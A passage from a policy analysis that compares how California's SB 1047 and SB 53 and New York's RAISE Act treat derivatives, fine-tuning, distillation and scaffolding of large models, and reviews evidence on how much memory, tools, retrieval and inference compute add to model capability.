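- a copy with post-training modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning"
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million
- a copy combined with other software

The bill defined a "post-training modification" as changing a model's capabilities "by any means". Its examples were fine-tuning, "providing the model with access to tools or data", removing safeguards, and combining the model with other software or integrating it into other software.

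A search engine or code interpreter is a tool, a retrieval system gives the model access to data, and a loop that runs the model until a test succeeds is other software. Memory is both data and software. Adding any of these to a covered model would clearly have produced a derivative under SB 1047, whereas under SB 53 a lawyer has to work out whether the addition is a "material modification".

But a tool still couldn't push a model over 10^26 operations, and only affected what the developer of an already covered model had to do.

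### Who answered for a derivative

SB 1047 would have made the developer of the original model mainly responsible for its derivatives. The bill defined a developer as someone who performed the initial training of a covered model, or who fine-tuned an existing covered model or derivative past the thresholds, so adding tools to a model did not make someone a developer.

If company A trained a model with 2×10^26 operations and company B built a product around it with memory and a code interpreter, B's product would have contained a derivative under SB 1047, but B would have had no duties as a developer. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned document defending the bill, explains that the bill placed obligations only on developers and on operators of large computing clusters, apart from a rule against contractors retaliating against whistleblowers. B has no developer duties under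 SB 53 either, but the two texts differ in the duties they place on A.

Some of A's duties extended only to derivatives "controlled by" A. It had to protect those from hackers, be able to shut them down, and report safety incidents affecting them within 72 hours. The bill didn't define control. If B downloaded A's weights and ran the model on its own machines, A presumably didn't control B's version, so these duties didn't cover it. If B used the model through A's API, A did control the copy, though perhaps not B's software around it.

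Other duties had no such limit. They concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before training, A had to write a protocol for testing whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol had to describe in detail how the tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications. A also had to take reasonable care to keep derivatives from posing such risks and to ensure that, as far as possible, people could trace a derivative's actions back to it.

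Under SB 1047, A could not have released a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model *or a derivative* would cause critical harm. Before publishing the model's weights, A would therefore have had to consider what a skilled outsider with good tools and plenty of time could do with them. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it assesses catastrophic risk, but doesn't specifically require it to test what other people's additions to a model could do.

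The definition of critical harm limited A's responsibility. It excluded harm if the model didn't materially contribute to the other software's ability to cause it. It also excluded harm that A hadn't caused or materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing the model. The section-by-section summary suggests that judges would often ask whether the attacker could have done the same damage anyway.

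The state could have sought a civil penalty for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the compute used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. At the prices above, A's training run cost about $375 million, so the maximum for a first violation would have been about $37 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

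SB 1047 would also have changed the outcome for the developer that switches on memory in September for a model it released in March. The September version would have been a derivative whether or not anyone considered the change substantial. Before offering it to customers, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care over safeguards.

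However, the bill waived the statement of compliance for a derivative if the developer had already filed one with the state for the parent. SB 53 can be more demanding, since it requires a new public report for a substantially modified version.

SB 1047 would also have made it harder than SB 53 does for a company to avoid the law by dividing up a model's training, for example between two subsidiaries that train it in turns. Like New York's present law, it defined a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert. It also would have required courts to disregard the boundaries between affiliated companies and hold them jointly liable if they had structured themselves to unreasonably avoid liability and that structure would frustrate recovery.

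### Where the derivative clause stopped

Every derivative had to come from a covered model. The company with the 3×10^25-operation model could have added any number of tools without creating a derivative, because its model was not covered. The most explicit language on tools in any of these bills did not apply to systems that started below the threshold.

Cursor's Composer 2.5 shows how much SB 1047's fine-tuning rule depended on the base model. By the rough estimate given earlier, Cursor used about 3.4×10^25 operations of its own on the model. That exceeds the rule's compute threshold, and would have cost about $64 million at $2 per H100-hour. But the base model, Kimi K2.5, appears to have been trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, so it wouldn't have been a covered model and Cursor wouldn't have become a developer under the bill.

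One part of SB 1047 did apply to models below the threshold. It would have barred a developer of a covered model from retaliating against an employee who told the authorities about an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model.

The treatment of cheap fine-tuning was odder. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative under the fine-tuning limb only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which buys about 5×10^24 operations at the prices above. B's medical fine-tune in the earlier example used 10^22 operations, which would cost about $19,000, so B's version was neither a new covered model nor a derivative under that limb.

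The other parts of the definition don't obviously cover B's version. It is neither an unmodified copy nor one whose modifications are unrelated to fine-tuning. It might count as a copy "combined with other software" once B puts it in an app, but nearly every model runs inside other software, so that reading would make the $10 million floor almost meaningless.

Read literally, the bill counted a copy of a model combined with a search engine as a derivative, but not a copy that someone had fine-tuned for a few thousand dollars to help with weapons. That omission matters because removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning is often cheap.

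It was probably a drafting mistake. The $10 million floor makes sense as a test of who becomes a new developer, which is how the section-by-section summary presents it. The summary defines a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model, with no minimum cost. Whoever wrote the summary apparently thought the bill covered more than its text does.

The mistake might have made little difference in practice. A's tests still had to cover the risks of post-training modifications, which included fine-tuning regardless of how much it cost. If B's cheap fine-tune caused a disaster, the state could argue that A's original model had "materially enabled" it, without showing that B's version was a derivative.

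SB 53 is clearly wider than SB 1047 on cumulative training. It counts later training, so in the earlier example another round of reinforcement learning raised a model's total from 9.5×10^25 operations to 1.05×10^26. SB 1047 had no clause that added later training to a model's total. It could cover a model through fine-tuning only if the parent model was already covered, and by the time the bill passed, its definition of "fine-tuning" included only work on covered models and their derivatives.

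California could still have argued that both rounds were part of training one model, which was therefore "trained using" more than 10^26 operations. That argument seems fair when the rounds are close together. It is weaker if the developer released the model in between, which would have given developers a way to avoid coverage.

### How the clause changed during 2024

When Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, the bill defined a derivative as a modified or unmodified copy of a model, or a model combined with other software. It set no threshold at which a heavily retrained model became the responsibility of someone other than the original developer.

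The early bill also defined covered models much more broadly. The version of 20 March covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024).

That second part is the only wording in any version of these bills that might have covered the company described in the first section. The test was similar performance, and the company's scaffolded model performs like one trained with several times the compute.

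Even so, the outcome would have been uncertain. The test applied to the performance of a *model*, so a developer could have argued that its model should be judged without the notes and the search engine. The state could have replied that they counted because the bill defined an AI model as a "machine-based system". The same argument supports the broad reading of SB 53, but it would have been stronger under a definition based on performance, because the state would not have had to treat a memory store as training.

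The benchmark test was difficult to define because it had to specify what a model should be similar to. The analysis records that Wiener had agreed to delete the words "in 2024" from the definition. If those words had stayed, the comparison might have been with what 10^26 operations could produce in 2024. As training methods improved, smaller models would have met that standard, and the bill would have covered a growing number of companies far from the frontier. Without a date, the standard would have risen along with the best models, but developers would have had to guess what it was.

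Under the March version, a model had a "hazardous capability" even if the capability appeared only after third-party experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model. To avoid the bill's heavier duties, a developer had to be able to reasonably exclude such a capability, with a margin for safety.

Legislators then narrowed the bill in stages. Under one draft, a fine-tuned model did not count as a derivative if the fine-tuning took more than 25 percent of the compute used to train the original. By June they had replaced that percentage with a fixed figure of 3×10^25 operations, removed the benchmark test, and added the $100 million cost test.

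The 25 percent rule and the fixed figure of 3×10^25 operations set the same threshold for a parent model trained with 1.2×10^26 operations. For larger parents, the fixed figure was the lower threshold, which favored the original developers. If the parent took 10^27 operations, the 25 percent rule would have left the original developer responsible until someone had added 2.5×10^26. Under the fixed figure, responsibility would have passed to the fine-tuner at 3×10^25, or 3 percent of the parent's training compute.

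Unlike the June version, the text of SB 1047 that the legislature passed in late August set a minimum cost for fine-tuning and listed copies combined with other software as a separate kind of derivative. The separate listing added little, since combining a model with other software already counted as a post-training modification.

### The open-source objection and the veto

Open-source developers objected that a company can't control what happens to a model after publishing its weights. Anyone can fine-tune the model, remove its safeguards or connect it to new tools, and the company can't take it back. The developers feared that making companies responsible for derivatives would stop them from releasing weights.

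The Assembly committee supported the bill but shared part of this concern. It noted that A would stay responsible for its model until someone else fine-tuned it with almost a third of the compute that defined a covered model. The committee doubted whether anyone could guarantee the model's safety under any amount of fine-tuning below that threshold.

As evidence, the committee compared the data used to train GPT-4 with the data needed to change a model's behaviour. Leaked specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI claimed that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth as much. The committee admitted that the leaked figure might be wrong, but even if it were off by a factor of ten, fine-tuning would still need only a tiny fraction of the original data. A few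 hundred dollars' worth of training can change what a model will do, and under the June text A would have been responsible for the result.

The section-by-section summary gives the supporters' reply. People who fine-tuned a model with less than $10 million of compute had no duties. A didn't need to be able to shut down copies that it had released and that other people were running. And A had to take only "reasonable care", which ordinary negligence law already requires of everyone. (In June, the bill had required "reasonable assurance" that the developer wouldn't produce a dangerous model or derivative, which sounds more like a guarantee.)

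The reply seems right about fine-tuners and shutdowns but is less convincing about releases. If tests showed that an outsider could probably turn A's model into a serious weapon, and nothing A did to the weights beforehand would prevent it, the only careful course might be to keep the weights private. Supporters of the bill would say that a company shouldn't publish the weights in that case. But the open-source developers had understood the bill correctly. The duty fell much harder on companies that release their weights than on companies that sell access through an API, because only companies selling access can watch for misuse and cut it off.

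Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, giving other reasons. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models might give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised models could prove equally dangerous. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He also wanted rules that could adapt to evidence about what AI systems can do.

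The first of these arguments, if it supports changing the definitions at all, supports widening them. It also applies to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The two bills differ more in the duties they impose. SB 1047 could have stopped a company from releasing a model and held it responsible for what others did with it, while SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Lighter duties reduce the harm when a crude definition covers the wrong model, but the definition still leaves out the small, dangerous models that Newsom described.

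### New York's distillation test

The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered some distilled models but had no category of derivatives. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model was a frontier model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, or if it was produced by applying "knowledge distillation" to such a model and its compute cost more than $5 million.

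At $2 an hour for an H100, $5 million buys about 2.7×10^24 operations. A distilled model could therefore qualify as a frontier model with less than 3 percent of the compute an ordinary one needed. The student model from the earlier example took 3×10^25 operations, which would cost about $56 million, so it would have qualified.

SB 1047 would not have covered that student model, because the bill counted only copies of a covered model as derivatives, and a student has its own weights. New York's lawmakers went further on distillation than California's ever had.

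The definition covered only supervised learning techniques, and the smaller model had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities". This excluded a student that was much weaker than its teacher or the same size. The teacher had to qualify through its own compute and cost, so a model distilled from another distilled model didn't count either. A developer might also have argued that the definition didn't cover reinforcement learning with a large model as the judge, because that isn't supervised learning.

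The act put its duties only on a "large developer", a person who had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. If developer A trained the teacher for $375 million and then the student for $56 million, the act covered both models. If developer B instead trained the same student from the output of A's model, the student was still a frontier model, but B had spent only $56 million, so it had no duties until it had made a second one.

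The distillation test would therefore mainly have kept large companies' smaller models under the law. It would have done little about a start-up cheaply copying the abilities of a rival's flagship model, which is the case people tend to worry about.

The $5 million cost floor in New York's distillation test was a late addition. The text introduced in March 2025, which the New York State Senate still publishes, treated any model distilled from a large frontier model as a frontier model. A company that had spent $375 million on a teacher model would have had to write a safety protocol for a student model that cost $50,000. The first revision kept this rule, and the second added the floor. Open States, a site that tracks state legislation, dates the second revision to 9 June, six days after the first.

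The June text differed from the present law in two other ways that matter for models sold or modified after release. If a company transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model to a buyer, the buyer became the large developer, even if it had trained nothing. Under the present law, buying the weights doesn't make anyone a frontier developer. But the June text had no clause adding later fine-tuning to the compute total, and it measured cost by the "final training run". A developer that trained a model in several stages could have argued that only the last stage counted toward the $100 million.

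### Testing with other software

The June text also had a rule about scaffolding in its definition of a safety protocol. The rule began in the introduced bill, which required a large developer to describe how its tests assessed whether a frontier model could be "misused, modified, combined with other software" or used to create another foundation model in a way that would produce "critical risk".

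The first revision, also published by the New York State Senate, broadened the rule. The tests also had to cover whether the model could evade the control of its developer or user, and whether someone could run it "with increased computational resources" in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. The second condition fits scaffolding that runs a hundred copies of a model on one problem or lets one copy work for a week.

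The rule was still in the bill when it passed. The final June text moved it into the paragraph on general testing but kept the references to modification, extra computing and other software. Before deployment, a large developer would have had to consider tools, memory and heavy inference, including what other companies might add.

The June text's other duties would have given those tests some practical effect. A large developer could not have deployed a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, development, evaluation or legal compliance. A company that connected an unreleased model to its internal systems and gave it long-term memory would therefore have been deploying it, which is not the case under the present law. The developer would also have had to review its protocol each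 year to account for changes in its models' capabilities, which would have covered a gain from new scaffolding.

When a person caused harm by misusing B's scaffolded product, A would have been responsible only if A's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result of A's conduct, and A could have prevented or reduced the harm with a different design, better security or safety protocols. The introduced bill would have made A's responsibility easier to prove, since it required only that A's activities made the harm substantially easier to cause or more likely.

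The 2026 amendment removed the testing rule. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists what a large frontier developer's framework must cover, and no item mentions tests with other software or extra computing.

Two law-firm summaries, Cooley's and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), list a yearly independent audit among the original act's requirements. The introduced bill required one, but the text that passed in June did not.

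### How New York dropped its own definitions

The distillation test and the testing rule were removed in the same negotiation. In December 2025, Hochul sent lawmakers a version of the RAISE Act with the whole text crossed out and replaced. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that the new text matched SB 53 almost word for word. Lapowsky, writing for the AI newsletter Transformer, reported the same, citing two people who had read the new text.

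The two sides seemed deadlocked at first because Hochul treated her proposal as a best offer, according to City & State New York (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) adds that she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill if lawmakers refused the California text. Assembly Member Alex Bores, one of the bill's two sponsors, then negotiated a compromise. It used California's law as the base and kept some of New York's provisions, such as the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but not the distillation test.

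Hochul's stated reason for the rewrite was consistency. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* quotes her as saying the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". She doesn't seem to have given a separate reason for dropping distillation, and it may have been removed only because California's definition didn't include it.

Industry pressure probably also contributed. Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reported that Hochul's proposal would remove key provisions that technology companies opposed. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open-source AI, opposed the distillation test. It argued that the test would require an open-source developer to assess and mitigate every potential risk from any smaller model that someone distilled from its own, which it called impossible.

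That objection overstates what the June text required. A developer had to test whether people could use its model to create another *frontier* model in a way that raised the risk of critical harm, which excluded student models costing $5 million or less. The objection was more accurate for the earlier drafts, which set no minimum cost. Even under the June text, though, a company that published its weights would have had to consider student models made by strangers. Open-source developers had raised the same difficulty about derivatives in California.

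In her memo on signing the bill, reprinted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul wrote that if a developer reports an incident involving a frontier model that an unaffiliated company has modified, the report may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. She evidently expected that a developer might sometimes have to report on another company's modified version without knowing everything about it.

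### Five cases under the old and new texts

The table applies each text to the same facts. The model below the threshold was trained with 3×10^25 operations. The model above the threshold was trained with 2×10^26, cost more than $100 million and belongs to company A, which has yearly revenue of more than $500 million. Company B is unrelated to A. The last column uses the readings of the current laws that seemed strongest in earlier sections.

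| Case | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | SB 53 and the RAISE Act now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer adds scaffolding to its own model below the threshold | Not covered, because a derivative needs a covered parent | Not covered | Not covered |
| A adds scaffolding to its own model above the threshold | The result is a derivative. A must assess the risk and take reasonable care before offering it | Still a frontier model. A's tests must consider other software and extra computing | Still a frontier model. A must publish a new report if the version is "substantially modified" |
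| B adds scaffolding to A's model above the threshold | The result is a derivative. A owes reasonable care, and B has no duties | A's tests must consider such additions in advance. B has no duties | A's existing duties continue. B has no duties |
| B fine-tunes A's model above the threshold | A answers for a derivative if the work costs over $10 million. B becomes a developer if it also uses at least 3×10^25 operations. Cheaper versions appear not to be derivatives | A's tests must consider modification. B has duties only after spending over $100 million on training frontier models | B has duties only if it uses at least 10^26 operations of its own |
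| A or B distils A's model into a student with 3×10^25 operations | Not covered, because the student isn't a copy | The student is a frontier model if it cost over $5 million. A has duties for its own student, but B has none until it has spent over $100 million | The student isn't a frontier model |

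## How much capability retrieval, memory and scaffolding add

Adding scaffolding to a model trained with less than 10^26 operations doesn't bring it under either law. How much this omission matters depends on how much capability scaffolding adds. The omission is trivial if memory and tools help a system about as much as a few percent more training compute would. But if they help as much as ten times the compute would, a model trained with a little over a tenth of the threshold can perform like one the laws cover.

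### The compute-equivalent gain

Improvements on different tests are hard to compare, since ten extra points on a maths exam may be worth more or less than ten on a test of web browsing. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a model's training compute would have to increase for it to do equally well without the addition.

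The gain from an addition is C′/C, where C is the compute used to train a model and C′ is the estimated compute that a similar model would need to match, without the addition, the first model's score with it.

Suppose the company in the first section trains its model with 3×10^25 operations, and its search engine and code interpreter have a gain of 5 on customers' programming tasks. Then

5 × (3×10^25) = 1.5×10^26,

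so on those tasks the system performs like a model trained with one and a half times the threshold amount. Both statutes still count only 3×10^25. Any gain above about 3.3 would lift this model's performance past the 10^26 mark. With a gain of 20, a model trained with just over 5×10^24 operations would get there.

The comparison applies only to those tasks. More training compute tends to improve a model at nearly everything, while a calculator improves it at arithmetic. The company's system could match a much larger model at programming and be no better than before at chemistry.

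Researchers often don't have a larger model with exactly the right score, so they estimate C′ from a trend. If multiplying training compute by r raises a score by d points, a later addition that raises it by e points has a gain of roughly r^(e/d). In one maths result, 200 times more compute added 20 points and a better method of checking solutions added 8, so the gain was 200^(8/20), or about 8. The method is fragile, however. It gave a gain of about 400 for an agent on a question-answering test, but the trend was based on only two data points, and Davidson and colleagues called the result very uncertain.

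### Estimates from 2023

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They took results from other researchers' papers and found that most of the additions they studied had gains above 5, and some above 20. Heim and Koessler later cited a range of 5 to 20, partly on the strength of this work. These are some of the estimates:

| Addition | Result | Compute-equivalent gain | Further training | Extra inference |
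|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | A model with 6.7 billion weights beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on facts, maths and dates | Over 20 | About 0.1% of the original | None |
| Retrieval (RETRO) | A model with 172 million weights beat one with 7.5 billion at predicting Wikipedia text | 43 | Under 3.3% | Under 10% |
| Prompts that elicit step-by-step reasoning | Helped a 62-billion-weight model more than growing it to 540 billion, on two maths tests | About 9 | None | Up to 10 times |
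| An agent that explores and tests several solutions (LATS) | GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on short programming problems | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |
| A million attempts per problem instead of a thousand (AlphaCode) | A model with 300 million weights beat one with 9 billion at competitive programming | Over 100 | None | 1,000 times |

The methods in the first two rows involved some fine-tuning, but counting it would hardly change the total training compute. Even if fine-tuning took 3.3 percent as much compute as the original training, the company in the example would add only 10^24 operations, for a total of 3.1×10^25.

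These models are tiny by current standards. The only pair near today's scale is GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were trained with about 2×10^24 and 2×10^25 operations, according to outside estimates. With the right scaffold, GPT-3.5 did better on those programming problems than GPT-4 did when given only a few examples, even though GPT-4 was trained with about ten times the compute.

The same additions sometimes did very little. Retrieval produced a gain of 43 on one collection of text and 8 to 17 on another, but almost none on two more. Toolformer got no better at translation, although it had a translation tool. When Davidson and colleagues looked again at step-by-step reasoning using newer models, they found smaller gains than before.

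A very high figure can also be misleading. If extra training compute barely improves a model's score on a test, almost any useful addition will look equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. Researchers may also prefer tests on which their method does well. For tasks such as running code or browsing the web, a model without tools can't do the job at all, so there is no sensible C′ to compare with.

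It is also unclear how gains combine when a developer adds several enhancements at once. If gains multiplied, retrieval with a gain of 5 and an agent loop with a gain of 10 would together give a gain of 50. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish, but didn't have the data to tell. A follow-up analysis, *forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, found the data still insufficient and recommended testing models directly for dangerous capabilities instead of relying on this metric. The fivefold gain in the example is therefore a reasonable illustration, but it shouldn't be treated as a constant.

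### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

More recent studies compare scores for the same model weights under different software. The largest difference is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions.

In September 2026, the foundation that runs the test tried OpenAI's flagship model with two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. Under the Standard harness, the model writes visible notes and carries forward only what it chose to put in them. Under the Provider Adapter harness, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compresses long conversations so that they still fit. The foundation ran both at several levels of reasoning effort:

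| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent are the best in each column, but they come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the second harness added 36 percentage points at the maximum setting and 45 at the high setting.

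On the games that both harnesses solved, runs with the Provider Adapter used 49 percent fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast, so the improvement didn't come from using more inference compute. Presumably the model repeated less of its earlier reasoning.

This is strong evidence that the way a system handles memory can greatly affect its performance. It is weaker evidence about models below the threshold, because Astra's training compute isn't public. OpenAI designed the context-management features for its own models, so Astra's training may have prepared it to use them. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. ARC Prize kept the Standard harness minimal so that it could compare companies fairly, and a developer with better memory software would have little reason to sell the version that scored 62.7 percent.

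Changing the model made an even bigger difference than changing the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8 percent under the Standard harness. Astra scored 55 points higher with the same harness.

### Scaffolds built by outsiders

ARC-AGI-2, an older test from the same foundation, consists of coloured-grid puzzles. The solver infers a rule from a few solved examples and gets two guesses at applying it to a new grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that Land built as an independent researcher, using models he had not helped train.

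For each puzzle, his software collects up to 29 separate attempts: 21 from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, seven from Google's Gemini 3 and one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Some attempts work from text, some work from a picture of the grids, and some involve writing a program to produce the answer. If the early attempts agree, the software stops. Otherwise, three copies of GPT-5.2 each read all the attempts, including the reasoning, and choose the two most likely answers.

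The system scored 72.9 percent on puzzles that Land hadn't seen. GPT-5.2 alone, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 52.9 percent, and Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 percent. So the scaffold added 20 points to the score of its strongest model. It also cost about 20 times as much per puzzle ($38.99 compared with $1.90), although failed calls to OpenAI's service probably inflated the bill.

Much of the skill lay in choosing among the attempts. On the hardest puzzles, most attempts tended to give the same wrong answer, so a majority vote would tend to pick it. On the public puzzles, the judges got seven more test grids right than a majority vote would have.

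Land also compares his result with 54 percent for "Gemini 3 Pro", but his table attributes that score to a scaffold that a company called Poetiq built around the model. ARC Prize verified the score, at a cost of $30 a puzzle. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) gives Gemini 3 Pro's baseline as 31 percent, so Poetiq's scaffold added 23 points to a model that Google had trained.

### Memory, retrieval and coding tools

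These systems change many things at once, so it's hard to tell how much any part contributes. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes the same problem with public scaffolds generally. Different teams built them with different budgets, and their published scores don't isolate each component's effect.

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents' source code, reports one attempt to measure the contribution of each component separately. The researchers behind a system called Agentic Harness Engineering started with an agent that could use only a command line, then had software revise its scaffold automatically. They credited long-term memory with 5.6 percentage points of improvement, tools with 3.3, and the software connecting the parts with 2.2. The revised instructions to the model lowered the score by 2.3 points.

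Memory was the most useful component, but its 5.6-point gain was far smaller than Astra's. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A player in an unfamiliar game has to remember what it has discovered, whereas a coding agent that forgets something can often read the file again.

None of the 2025 and 2026 studies discussed here measures the effect of retrieval alone. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) comes closest. It compared three scaffolds on five models, using a test of general assistants whose questions often require searching the web. According to Mingbird (2026), the choice of scaffold changed a single model's score by as much as 28 points, but search was only one part of those scaffolds.

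There is more evidence on programming, much of it from SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a system can fix real problems in open-source software. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares published scores and shows Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixing 33.6 percent of the problems with the SWE-agent scaffold and 53.6 percent with PatchPilot. xAI's Grok 4 gained 14 to 16 points when moved from SWE-agent to xAI's own scaffold, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. The same paper found that six leading models differed by only 4.9 points on a harder version of the test when all used the same standard scaffold. A customer choosing among the best models might therefore gain more from a better scaffold than from a different model.

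Some of these comparisons are very noisy. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on 15 customer-service tasks and got success rates between 40 and 67 percent, depending on the scaffold. The difference is only four tasks, and chance alone could shift a score by about two.

### Replacing training compute with inference

Running many attempts, as Land's system does, uses compute for answering instead of training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated how far one can replace the other.

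Pistillo and Villalobos started from a model whose size and training data are in the usual efficient proportion. Such a model needs somewhat fewer operations to produce one token than the square root of its training compute, so about 10^11 for a model trained with 10^24. A developer can use more compute at inference by having the model reason for longer or try repeatedly. They estimated that 100 to 1,000 times more inference can usually replace about 100 times as much training compute, after which the benefit levels off. The benefit extends further in maths and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more inference can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute.

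One of the results behind these estimates fits the running example neatly. On a maths test, ten times as many attempts helped about as much as five times the training compute. At that rate, the company could make its 3×10^25-operation model perform like one trained with 1.5×10^26 on similar problems by having it try each problem ten times and picking the best answer. If each attempt takes 5,000 tokens, the ten attempts use

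10 × 2 × (3×10^11) × 5,000 = 3×10^16 operations,

a billionth of the compute used to train the model. None of it counts toward either threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos thought cost might limit this way around the rules, since answering every question ten times makes a service about ten times as expensive to run. This is a good argument about mass-market products, but it is much weaker for someone who needs only a few very good answers, such as a plan for a single cyberattack, because the total bill stays small.

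Maths and coding probably benefit most from generating many answers, because correct ones are relatively easy to recognise. A program, for example, either passes its tests or doesn't. Generating a hundred business strategies is less useful if nobody can tell which is best.

These estimates rest on data from 2022 to 2024, and newer work doesn't provide a clean update. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) writes that a capability needing 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 with enough inference, but offers this as an illustration, not a measurement. Recent test results suggest that no single exchange rate between training and inference compute will hold, because how a developer uses inference seems to matter at least as much as the amount. In Land's table, GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI's more expensive version, costs eight times as much per puzzle as GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting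 and scores 1.3 points more. Land's own system costs 20 times as much and scores 20 points more. Astra did better with its second harness while using fewer tokens.

### Gains that don't last or don't transfer

A scaffold that does well on one test may not help much elsewhere. Poetiq later reported 75 percent on ARC-AGI-2 with GPT-5.2 and said it hadn't specially trained or adjusted the model. But an observer objected that the approach was specific to this kind of puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC Benchmarks Fall Marks Another Casualty of Relentless AI Optimization*. ARC Prize is similarly cautious about Astra's games, which have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work.

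Even on a single test, a new scaffold may help with some tasks and hurt with others. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 with two scaffolds on 39 tasks in reproducing scientific results. It completed 32 tasks (82.1 percent) with both, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks, so each scaffold must have succeeded on six where the other failed. Some of this may be luck, but *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found a similar pattern across several tests. An average score can therefore stay the same while a system gains a particular ability, including a dangerous one.

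Leaving scaffolding out of a training-compute threshold is a more serious omission if scaffolding mostly helps weaker models, because models below the threshold can then catch up with those above it. If it mostly helps the strongest models, its main effect is to extend the lead of models already above the threshold.

The evidence is mixed. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefited more from these additions, and that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. *AgencyBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 improved by 20.5 percent when it switched from a general scaffold to Anthropic's own, while two open models, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, improved by 10.6 and 8.6 percent. That test used only ten scenarios, and a model's maker may train it to work with its own scaffold.

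*Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, by contrast, set out to test the hypothesis that frontier models need less help from scaffolds and so gain less from them. The coding scores fit this hypothesis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores varied by 20 points across scaffolds, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2 and 77.6 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the Opus range combines two versions of the model and covers fewer scaffolds.

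Both patterns could be right. A model has to be good enough to use a tool well, but once it can do most of a task unaided, the tool adds less. The largest gains would then go to models of middling capability, which might well include one trained with 3×10^25 operations. *Mingbird*, which studies open models with 2 to 35 billion weights, says the harness studies it compares itself with didn't cover small models running on local computers, so there is less evidence about the models furthest below the threshold.

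Newer models can also erase a scaffold's advantage. Land submitted his system in December 2025, and when he published his results in February, he wrote that newer models had narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost. IntuitionLabs lists GPT-5.4 Pro at 83.3 percent in March 2026, ten points above his system. Heim and Koessler reported that training compute grew fourfold a year, and at that rate a fivefold gain equals roughly 14 months of growth.

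If the new model catches up because its developer used more than 10^26 operations, the laws already cover it, but if it catches up through better data and methods, it may stay below the threshold. Either way, people can build scaffolds around the new model too. IntuitionLabs also lists two later systems of this kind, from Confluence Lab and Imbue, with scores of 97.9 and 95.1 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Any particular scaffold's advantage may be temporary, but there may usually be some scaffold that makes the current models considerably better.

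### Dangerous capabilities below the threshold

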